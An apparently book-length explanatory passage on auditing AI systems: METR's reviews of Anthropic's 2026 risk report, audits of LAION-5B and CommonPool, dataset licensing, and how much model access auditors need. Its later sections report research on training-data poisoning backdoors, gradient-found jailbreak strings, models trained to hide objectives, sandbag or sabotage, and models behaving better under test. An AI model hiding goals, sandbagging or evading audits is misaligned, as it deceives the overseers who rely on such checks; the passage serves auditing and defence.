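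Statements that a safeguard is running also need to be checked against records. According to a blog commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the Anthropic report of the same name describes a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous material, that had a gap in its coverage for eleven months without anyone at the company noticing. Anthropic revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as a result. An auditor who asked for a month of the classifier's logs, instead of the document that described it, might have found the gap sooner.

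When records are unavailable, written answers from the company can partly substitute for them. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist". METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers had made it more confident that its test results were not misleading. Such answers are still the company's own claims, but they are more specific than a system card and give a later auditor something definite to check.

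### METR's reviews of the August 2026 Risk Report

The most closely examined document of this kind so far is probably the 186-page report that Anthropic published on 14 August 2026. It covered February to July and included unreleased models. One of them, "Model 2", appeared to be more powerful than the company's best public model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the cybersecurity incidents. METR reviewed the section on misalignment in October and the section on automated research in November, and had very different amounts of evidence for the two reviews.

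Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight" because they had only the internal version of the report. They could check whether the argument was coherent and the cited evidence sufficient, but they could not trace a figure to a log. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing. The reviewers made small changes after its comments, none of which altered a conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

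The reviewers of the section on automated research received far more material, because METR was also working inside the company to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They received a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and conversations with researchers (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

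The main dispute was over a factor of 2. Anthropic's safety policy contains an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI development. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions in the version that took effect in July. For the threshold to be met, Anthropic must observe or expect that its models' overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI doing the research, rather than something else, such as more computing power.

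In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private report was less definite. According to Brinsa, the version METR read gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

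An auditor who compared the public sentence only with Anthropic's central estimate would have found no mismatch, since the estimate was below 2. But the public sentence left out Anthropic's uncertainty. Nobody can measure the speed of research very precisely, so with an estimate just below 2, the company could be on either side of the threshold. Readers of the private version learned that the answer was probably no but might well be yes, while readers of the public version learned only that it was no. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was on the high side counts in its favour, but METR seems right that the public wording was too firm for an estimate so close to a threshold the company had set itself.

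The two versions also show why an auditor has to check what a figure measures. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes the public claim as a comparison between the speed of research with AI and without it. The threshold in Cotra's summary compares the models' present rate of improvement with a past rate. These measures can differ. For example, if researchers work three times as fast but spend most of the week waiting for computers to finish their experiments, the models may improve only slightly faster than before.

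In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models that existed on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. A reader who looked only for the overall rating would miss this disagreement.

Anthropic's public position changed at about the same time, when it stated in a securities filing that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and was writing personally, thinks the company had already met it. Outsiders are poorly placed to settle the question. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's review of the risk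 report also came out twelve weeks after the report, which is a long delay when assessing how quickly the models are improving.

### The danger of form-filling

The Nimrod, a British military aircraft, is a strong example for people who distrust documentation. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, shortly after the manufacturer had completed a safety case for the aircraft. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's report on the official inquiry he led, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had treated the safety case as paperwork. They had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified". As long as nobody read the safety case closely, it made everyone feel safer than they were, even though the work behind it was missing.

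The same could easily happen to AI documentation. A developer can fill in every heading of a model card with sentences that commit it to nothing, and a regulator that only checks for the headings will accept it. Even a detailed document can list its own weaknesses as a formality. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points in the August report but leaves its conclusions unchanged.

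Documentation is useful because a company has to answer for written claims that turn out to be false, which it could avoid by writing nothing down. Anthropic had to correct its count of three incidents because it had published that count, and METR could object to the staff survey because Anthropic had reported the results. In California, SB 53 also makes some false claims of this kind unlawful.

That defence works only for claims specific enough to be proved wrong. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is specific enough, and METR could compare it with a figure of 1.97. A "low" rating for catastrophic risk is much harder to refute, because a year without a catastrophe is compatible with almost any rating. The most important sentence in a risk report may therefore be the hardest to check. Companies also have an incentive to write vaguely once they know that somebody will trace their claims. An auditor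 can counter this by marking each important statement as confirmed, contradicted or too vague to check, and publishing how many are too vague. The auditor can also ask the company, before the next report, which observation would make it change a rating from "low" to "moderate", and record the answer with a date.

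## Examining the training data

A datasheet describes a dataset as its creators understood it, and nobody has read the largest datasets in full. CommonPool, a public collection of captioned images from the web, has 12.8 billion entries, and viewing one per second without a break would take about 400 years. Auditors either draw a random sample and generalise from it, or search the whole collection for something specific. An auditor who picks the wrong approach can find no problems and still have little evidence that the dataset is free of them.

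The usual methods are below. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and a classifier is a program that sorts items into categories.

| What the auditor looks for | Usual method | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and licence | Trace items to their first publisher; compare the licence at each stage | The oldest copy online is not the original; the licence covers the code and not the data |
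| Who is represented | Count groups in a random sample and compare them with the people the system will serve | The data do not record the group, and guesses from names or faces are unreliable |
| Label quality | Experts relabel a random sample without seeing the existing labels | The experts share the labellers' mistake |
| Duplicates | Hash matching for identical copies; near-duplicate search for altered ones | Reworded copies escape; standard legal wording sets off false alarms |
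| Personal data | Keyword and pattern searches, then checks by hand | Random digits look like card numbers; tools built for English miss other languages |
| Illegal or harmful content | Hash matching against lists of known material; classifiers | Hash lists miss new material; classifiers make mistakes in both directions |
| Leaked test questions | Search the training text for long runs of words from the test | Translations and rewordings escape |
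| Planted examples | Search for odd repeated phrases; check who could edit each source | A well-made example looks ordinary |

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose that a fraction p of the entries are bad in some way, and that the auditor draws n entries at random. Each draw misses the bad entries with probability 1 − p, so the whole sample misses them with probability (1 − p)^n. If the sample is clean, the auditor can rule out any p so large that a clean sample would have come up less than 5 per cent of the time. The borderline value satisfies

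(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

After n clean draws, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of bad entries is below about 3/n. Three hundred clean draws put it below about 1 in 100, which is why the auditor of the invented chatbot needed 300 requests. By the same rule, if the true rate is p, the auditor needs about 3/p draws for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad entry.

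The calculation assumes that the sample is random and that reviewers recognise every bad entry, and both assumptions often fail. The first 300 rows of a file are not a random sample, because files are often grouped by source. If reviewers notice only half of the bad entries, the bound doubles to 6/n. An auditor can estimate that share by secretly adding known bad entries to the sample and counting how many the reviewers catch.

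### The abuse images in LAION-5B

In 2022 the non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a list of more than 5.8 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. Developers trained Stable Diffusion and other popular image generators on parts of it. LAION had filtered the dataset for illegal content before releasing it. In September 2023 a researcher who had seen suspicious keywords in the image descriptions tipped off David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, according to Fortune (2023).

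Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, looked for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) with a combination of methods. The search began with the scores that LAION's own classifier had given to sexually explicit images, Notebookcheck reports, which cut the collection down to a manageable size. Thiel then used:

- Perceptual hashes, from a Microsoft tool called PhotoDNA. These barely change when someone resizes or recompresses a picture, so they can match altered copies of known images.
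- Cryptographic hashes, which change completely if a single pixel does. They match only identical files but almost never give a false alarm.
- Nearest-neighbour searches, which start from one image and retrieve those that most resemble it. They can lead to pictures that are on no list.
- Classifiers trained to recognise such material.

The researchers did not view the images. They reported matches to the American clearing house for such material, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations validated 1,008. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset*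 (2023) reports that the team went through more than 32 million entries and thought the count was probably "a significant undercount". One reason is that any abusive image the classifier had scored as harmless would have been excluded at the start.

A random sample would have been almost useless here. The 1,008 validated images amount to about 1 in 5.8 million entries, so an auditor would have needed roughly 17 million draws for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. At one image a second, checking them would take more than two years of full-time work, and any such image may be a crime to possess. Counting all 3,226 suspected instances, the auditor would still have needed more than 5 million draws. A sample of a million would have had about an 84 per cent chance of containing none of the validated images, and the auditor could then have concluded only that the collection probably held fewer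 than 17,500 of them. The validated images were about 180 times as concentrated in the entries that Thiel's team searched as in the whole collection.

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a revised version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. For the revision, LAION (2024) compared its stored hashes with lists from child-protection organisations and from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links. About 14 million hashes from the Canadian Centre produced 1,129 matches, while 2.2 million from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, produced 18. If LAION had used only the British list, it would have found less than 1 per cent of the links it removed. An auditor who reports "no matches" therefore needs to name the list used.

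The figure of 2,236 is better read as a count of known files. LAION calls it a strict upper bound because many of the links were probably dead by then, but that holds only for material the organisations already knew about. LAION also used cryptographic hashes, which would miss a resized copy, and Thiel's other methods had found new candidates that outside parties later verified.

The revised version also omits tens of millions of other images that had both a high classifier score and suspicious keywords. As a side effect, the illegal links are harder to find by comparing the old and new versions, because most of the removed links are innocent. But LAION distributed links, and it could not recall the copies that others had already made or the models they had trained. LAION also complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist the day before publication. The complaint is reasonable,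 since an earlier private warning would have let it take the links down sooner.

### Personal data in CommonPool

Random sampling works much better for things that are merely uncommon. For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1 per cent of CommonPool, 12.8 million entries, in April 2025. CommonPool's datasheet already described the presence of sensitive data as "highly likely". The researchers wanted to know what kinds of sensitive data it contained, how much there was, and whether the creators' privacy measures had worked.

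The sample's 12.8 million entries were too many to read, so the researchers searched them with software. One program extracted the text inside each image and another flagged possible names, addresses and identity numbers. The second program made many mistakes, such as treating random strings of digits as bank account numbers, so people checked every item included in the counts. The researchers found credit cards with security codes, passports, driving licences, and birth certificates, some of them children's.

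For job applications, the researchers estimated the total in CommonPool. They ran a keyword search on a sample of one thousandth of the dataset, which returned 3,770 entries, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. Removing illegible, irrelevant and obviously fake documents left 805. The researchers then looked for each applicant online and kept only documents that shared at least three details with a public profile or news article, which left 168. This suggests that the full dataset contains about 168,000, with a 95 per cent interval of 136,000 to 200,000. The true number is probably higher, because the keyword search missed some documents and many real people have no public profile.

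They also tested the face-blurring tool that CommonPool applies by default. They ran Amazon's face detector on 100,000 random images and reviewed the 1,445 in which it detected a face but the original tool did not. Human reviewers confirmed 854 real human faces. Scaled up to the full dataset, this means the tool misses faces in 100 to 119 million images. Most of the missed faces are tiny, so fewer people are recognisable than this estimate suggests. However, the estimate excludes faces that both detectors missed, because reviewers never saw them.

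Verified job applications occur about once in 76,000 entries, so the sample of 12.8 million entries contained about 170. A sample of the same size from LAION-5B would be expected to contain only about two of the 1,008 validated abuse images, because they are much rarer.

Any dataset made of links can also lose content over time. By April 2025, 21.4 per cent of the images in Hong and colleagues' sample no longer downloaded, although all of them had two years earlier. About a fifth of these failures occurred because websites refused permission. An auditor who downloads such a dataset today will not get the same data a developer trained on in 2023, and should ask the developer for its stored copy.

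Unlike Thiel's study, this one did not produce a cleaned dataset. Hong and colleagues report no withdrawal or correction of CommonPool. Users had already downloaded CommonPool and related datasets more than 2 million times. The researchers mainly recommend legal changes. They want American states to stop treating indiscriminately scraped personal data as "publicly available", a category that some privacy laws exempt.

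### Where the data came from, and who may use them

A licence sets out what others may do with a dataset, such as whether they may use it commercially. Some licence information tends to get lost when websites gather many small datasets into large collections, according to an MIT News article on the largest audit of the problem.

In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) audited 1,858 text datasets, from 44 collections, that developers use for fine-tuning. Annotators gathered every licence statement they could find on the hosting sites and in the accompanying papers. They then looked for a licence that each dataset's creators had given to the data itself, because many projects license only their code. They sorted the licences by whether they allowed commercial use, required credit, and required anyone who adapted the data to share the result on the same terms.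 If a dataset had several licences, they used the strictest one.

More than 70 per cent of the datasets had no specified licence on the popular hosting sites. The annotators reduced this to 30 per cent, so in many cases a licence existed but nobody had copied it to the hosting site. Of the licences they analysed on Hugging Face, 66 per cent belonged in a different category of permitted use from the one the site listed, and the site's label was often more permissive than the author intended. Experts chose the 44 collections for their popularity, so these rates describe widely used fine-tuning data in 2023 and may not hold for other datasets.

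The method cannot establish whether an author had the right to grant the licence. For example, someone who copies a thousand newspaper articles cannot give others permission to use them by labelling them free for any use. Mahari and colleagues recorded the licences that authors declared and left ownership to be settled case by case.

They released their records with a search tool so that developers could select datasets by licence. A revised account appeared in a journal as Longpre, Mahari and Chen (2024), *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI*. A later study, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), follows 28,724 chains from a dataset through a model to an application, all labelled as permissive, and checks whether the licence text and copyright notices those licences depend on are present. Some developers avoid the problem by starting with text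 they know they may use. EleutherAI's *The Common Pile v0.1* describes two years spent assembling 8 terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain text.

An auditor needs to know where data came from to judge whether they are accurate, as well as whether their use is permitted. Researchers had used a set of facial photographs from Kaggle, a data-sharing site, to train programs to detect strokes. Adrian Barnett, a medical statistician, ran a reverse image search and traced four of the pictures to an old paper in a Canadian dental journal. The set contained people with Bell's palsy, a different cause of facial drooping, along with politicians and celebrities. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) reports that Kaggle did nothing when Barnett told it the data were scientific nonsense, and removed them only after the dental journal complained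 about copyright. *Scientific Reports* retracted a paper that had used the pictures, and two others that relied on unverifiable data.

A second dataset that Barnett had criticised, a table of stroke patients' health measurements, was still online in July 2026. A new preprint defended its use of the dataset on the grounds that more than 100 papers had used it before, a figure taken from Barnett's own work warning against it. Wide use doesn't show where data came from, so an auditor should keep asking until someone can name the hospital that supplied it.

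### Labels, and the people in the data

To check labels, the auditor has experts relabel a random sample without seeing the existing labels. Suppose they relabel 400 patient records and disagree with 20 of the existing labels. The error rate is about 5 per cent, and could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. But the errors may be concentrated in one group. If 15 of the 20 fall among the 40 patients over the age of 85, more than a third of that group's labels are wrong, and the model will learn less about these patients than about others, even though they may need it most. The auditor should also report where the experts disagree among themselves, since this limits how accurate any label could be.

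Relabelling cannot reveal every problem with the labels. In the stroke photographs, an expert would have spotted the celebrities but often could not have told from a picture alone why a face drooped, so the auditor also needed a record of each patient's diagnosis. In the hospital score, every label could have been correct and still have measured spending instead of illness. The auditor should ask what the label stands for before paying anyone to check it.

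Counting who is in the data is similarly difficult because many datasets leave out the relevant characteristics, as the hospital's claims left out race. Guessing them from names or faces is a poor substitute. Hong and colleagues used Amazon's tool to estimate age and gender, and warned that its estimates may be biased. A random sample of 1,000 also contains only about ten members of a group that makes up 1 per cent of the data. The auditor can draw a separate sample from each group where the records allow it.

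Cleaning can change who is represented or protected. In CommonPool, the faces that the blurring tool missed were on average smaller and darker than those it caught, and the Amazon tool gave them lower age estimates. Hong and colleagues suggest this may be because face detectors are known to perform worse on darker skin, although brightness is a rough measure of skin tone and poor lighting also makes a face look darker. An auditor should test each filter on different groups and also examine the filtered data.

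### Copies and leaked test questions

Duplicates give some material more influence over the model than the model's creators intended, and models are more likely to memorise what they see repeatedly. The auditor can find identical copies by comparing hashes, but altered copies need a near-duplicate search. A program splits each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words, then divides the number of runs that two documents share by the total number of distinct runs across both. Changing one word in the middle of a 100-word notice affects five of its 96 runs, so the two versions still overlap by 90 per cent. Changing every fifth word reduces the overlap to zero, even if a reader would see at once that one text came from the other.

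A billion documents form about half a billion billion pairs, so in practice a program searching for duplicates reduces each document to a short signature and compares only documents whose signatures partly match. The search still has to cover the whole dataset, because if a document appears twice, a random 0.1 per cent sample has only a one-in-a-million chance of containing both copies.

Test questions can leak into the training data by the same route, when someone posts a test online and a later crawl collects it. The model may then reproduce memorised answers, so its score overstates what it can do. CommonPool's creators removed images that also appeared in their test sets. For text, the auditor searches the training data for long runs of words from each question. This search misses translations and paraphrases, and it wrongly flags questions that quote a famous speech.

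Suppose the auditor finds 200 of a test's 1,000 questions in the training data. The model answers 90 per cent of those correctly and 60 per cent of the rest, for a published score of 66 per cent. The 60 per cent figure is closer to the model's true ability, but it may not be exact, because widely copied questions may also be easier. The best check is to test the model on new questions of the same difficulty that have never been online. This works even when the developer keeps the training data secret, and a large drop in the score is good evidence of a leak.

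### Planted documents

Some bad examples come from poisoning attacks, in which someone plants documents in the training data to teach the model a behaviour they have chosen. This is often a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase, so ordinary tests can easily miss it. The open web is an obvious place to plant such documents, because anyone can publish on it.

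In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The study was a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the model's numerical weights), and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The documents were meant to create a harmless backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish when its input contained a trigger phrase.

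The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The number of planted examples also mattered far more than their share of the data when the researchers fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

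An auditor who relies on random sampling needs a very large sample to catch so few documents. If k of a dataset's N documents are planted, their rate is k/N, and by the 3/n rule the auditor needs to sample about 3N/k documents. The largest model in the study trained on about 260 billion tokens, or word fragments. At 1,000 tokens per document, that is 260 million documents, and an auditor would need to read about 3 million of them for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one of the 250. If the dataset grows tenfold and 250 documents still suffice, the auditor has to read ten times as many documents, though the attacker doesn't have to plant any more. The auditor would also have to recognise a planted document. Gibberish is easy to spot, but a subtler attack might use text that looks ordinary.

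The result has limits. Souly and colleagues tested models only up to 13 billion parameters, well short of a frontier model, and producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than sabotaging code for one particular customer. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. But the finding is strong enough that nobody should assume planted text is harmless because it makes up a tiny fraction of a dataset.

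Auditors can do more by narrowing down where planted text could have entered. They can ask which sources outsiders could edit, and compare the files with hashes the developer computed when it collected them. LAION computed its image hashes in 2023 to guard against anyone replacing the pictures behind its links, and only later used them to find abuse material. Fine-tuning data deserve particular attention because they often come from outside contractors and the datasets are small enough for sampling to help. If 100 of 10,000 examples were planted, a random sample of about 300 would probably include at least one.

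### When the developer withholds the data

Developers of frontier models rarely let outsiders see their training data, and the public summaries that the European Union requires describe it only at the level of datasets and web domains. An auditor, or a newspaper that suspects a company of copying its articles, therefore has to infer the training data's contents from the model itself.

Sometimes a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage from its training data. Hong and colleagues recount that researchers have extracted memorised text, including personal information, from ChatGPT, and near-copies of training images from Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen. A close match of this kind is strong evidence that the material was in the data, but not of where the developer got it, since another website may have quoted it. Failing to extract a text shows very little about whether it was in the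 data, because models memorise only a small part of their training data.

A membership inference test checks whether a particular text was in a model's training data. A language model tends to assign slightly higher probability to text it was trained on than to other text. It also assigns high probability to clichés, so the tester needs a comparison. In the most thorough tests, the tester trains a set of reference models, some with the text and some without, and checks which group the suspect model more closely resembles.

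Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried one of the strongest membership inference tests on models of up to 1 billion parameters. It worked better than chance, but in practical settings its AUC was below 0.7. AUC is the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen outside one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This test relies on reference models, and tests that skip them to save computation have proved brittle. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the signal also weakens as developers train on more text and go over it fewer times, as they do with the largest models. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) finds markedly better results for data used in fine-tuning.

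A test with an AUC of 0.7 cannot settle whether a company used one particular article, but it gives stronger evidence about a whole archive because the tester can pool the results. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, this AUC means that training texts score about three-quarters of a standard deviation higher on average than other texts. Across 100 of the newspaper's articles and 100 comparable texts that the developer cannot have had, that gap would be about five times the uncertainty due to chance.

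The hard part is finding comparable texts. Articles published after the model's training are unsuitable, because the model predicts text about recent events less well whether or not it trained on the newspaper. Unpublished drafts from the same period as the articles being tested might work, if the newspaper kept enough of them. Without such a comparison, a confident claim that a test has detected someone's work in a model's training data deserves suspicion.

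Inferring what the training data contain is a poor replacement for looking at them. A company that refuses to hand over the data may still agree to run a search that the auditor designs. The auditor can include in the search some passages that the company admits using and some invented ones that appear nowhere. If the search misses any of the admitted passages or reports finding any of the invented ones, the auditor knows not to trust its other results.

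## How much access to the model an auditor needs

Companies that keep their training data private usually also limit auditors' access to the model. For years auditors asked for more access than companies offered, with little evidence on either side about how much it would help. Researchers have since compared auditors who had different levels of access to the same models. Outputs alone are nearly enough to answer some questions but useless for others. Even auditors with access to the weights have missed some hidden behaviours.

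### The case against black-box audits

When Casper and colleagues made their argument in January 2024, outside auditors of the leading models could generally do little more than send inputs and read outputs. There are too many possible inputs to test them all, so these auditors have to guess which ones matter. Ordinary questions may never trigger a backdoor, for example. A developer who knows the auditor's questions can also train the model to answer them correctly without fixing the underlying fault. Asking a language model to explain its answer doesn't help much, because the explanation often doesn't match the computation that produced the answer.

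With white-box access, the auditor can search for failures systematically. A program uses the model's weights to calculate a gradient, which shows how much each small change to the input would push the model towards a failure. The auditor makes the most damaging change, recalculates and repeats. The method works best on images, because pixels can change by tiny amounts, but researchers have adapted it to text. The text version produces strings of apparent gibberish that get a chatbot to answer requests it would normally refuse, and that a human tester would almost never think of. Some strings that researchers found using open models also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2, so an outsider can sometimes get part of the benefit without seeing the target's weights.

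Activations can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to appeal to conservative or liberal users. With outputs alone, the auditor can only collect conversations in which this doesn't happen. With activations, the auditor can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal numbers. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't tailor its answers to them.

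The paper surveys techniques but doesn't measure how much more an auditor finds by using them, which left room for disagreement. In the 2024 mathbabe blog post *Black box auditing is fine*, the algorithmic auditor Cathy O'Neil argues that an auditor should decide whether something is going wrong and leave tracing the cause to the engineers who will fix it. She also sees no need to guess at inputs, because a company's historical records show how its system treated real people.

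This is a good reply for systems like the hospital score, which affected many patients and left records of what happened to them. But an auditor needs access to those records too. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing scores with health data, which nobody could have obtained by querying the software. For frontier models, the worst harms have not happened yet, so there are no records of them.

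*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit but doesn't settle when an auditor needs more access. It claims that black-box tests have the advantage of guaranteed results that match how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee fails if the developer tampers with the model's answers, or if the model detects a test and behaves better than usual.

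### Finding what a model hides

In 2025 Anthropic trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then challenged four teams to identify it. The objective was a kind of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores answers instead of doing what the developers want. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. The team that failed had only API access, so it could send the model inputs and receive outputs but could not examine its weights or training data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) contrasts this team with a successful one that had both the weights and the training data. Because the teams differed in access to both, the comparison can't show which of the two mattered.

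The researchers who ran the game also used methods that don't require access to the weights. In one, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. In another, the auditor removes the chat format and has the model continue raw text. Either method may reveal things the model has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant.

One model and four teams are too few to generalise from, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and extra training to stop it disclosing that behaviour. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the auditor and investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if at least one of the auditor's ten final guesses was right.

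The automated auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of investigations when it used ordinary chat. The best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as raw text. White-box tools did worse, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit but lowering it by three or four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. A tool that altered activations to make the models more honest cut overall success to 22.3 per cent, because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the auditor wasted time on false leads.

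These results weaken the claim that more access always helps an auditor, but they don't show that a model's internals are useless. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, is far from the strongest model now available, and it often failed to follow up good evidence. For example, when one audited model cheated on programming tests, a white-box tool correctly pointed to features connected with programming contests, but the auditor then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. The auditor also never saw any training data, which may be what helped the human teams in 2025. The successful black-box tools are not available in an ordinary chat window, so a company that offers an auditor only its public app withholds these too.

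A model may also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and another team tried to identify the sandbaggers. The auditing team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying the prompts and examining activations. It judged only one model correctly, because it flagged all three models that weren't sandbagging and considered one of the two sandbaggers fit for release. With up to 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune the models, it judged two of the five correctly, which is still slightly worse than guessing.

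Fine-tuning was much better at recovering the hidden ability than at proving that a model was sandbagging. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too. An auditor who mainly needs to know what a model can do can accept that ambiguity. The example had to come from the same test, since training on other tasks didn't work. The models in this experiment had been deliberately trained to sandbag, and sandbagging that arises another way may be harder to undo.

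Auditing is much easier when the model doesn't try to hide what it is doing. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's auditing methods on three models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it, and on two harmless models. A human working with an automated auditor caught all three saboteurs and cleared both harmless models.

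### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues point out that the debate about access neglects two other things an auditor can ask for: more data, in the form of queries to the model, and more computing power to analyse the answers. For each task, they trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job. They varied each probe's level of access, number of queries and size, which represented the auditor's computing power, and measured its accuracy for every combination of the three.

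The lowest level of access was the model's output alone. The next level added the raw score or word probabilities behind the output, and further levels added the model's hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers then drew contour lines through the combinations of resources that gave equal accuracy. If a line slopes, the auditor can make up for less of one resource with more of another. If it runs parallel to the access axis, more access doesn't improve accuracy.

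The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a lender's model approves 60 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of the other, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues used 1,650 small models and found that more access reduced the average error of the estimate by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large.

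This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, and the main difficulty is collecting enough of them. If an auditor compares the lender's model's approvals for 50 random applicants from each group, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.10 through chance alone, which is most of the gap. With 5,000 applicants from each group, the typical error falls to about 0.01. The auditor should therefore ask for more queries rather than access to the weights.

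In the second task, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. For example, the model rejects an applicant, but the developer reports the "yes" that the model gave to a similar applicant. Goyal and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the probes separated substituted answers from honest ones. AUROC is another name for the AUC used for membership tests. Guessing scores 0.50 and perfect separation scores 1.

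With only yes-or-no outputs, the probes scored 0.50 regardless of the amount of data or computing power. A "yes" looks the same whoever it belongs to, so the auditor would already need to know what the model should have output. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, and the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it still carries traces of the input that later layers have lost. These gains bring the average to only about 0.69, so auditors with full access would still miss many substitutions unless they also had plenty of data. The benefit of more data levelled off at around 100 queries per model.

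The third task was to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probes learned from transcripts in which the model had instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. Here one hidden layer made most of the difference:

| What the auditor has | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

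Each further layer added 0.01 or less. But the pattern varied between models. With only the reply text, the probes scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, where more transcripts could make up for the missing layers. An access rule that a regulator bases on one model may therefore be wrong for another.

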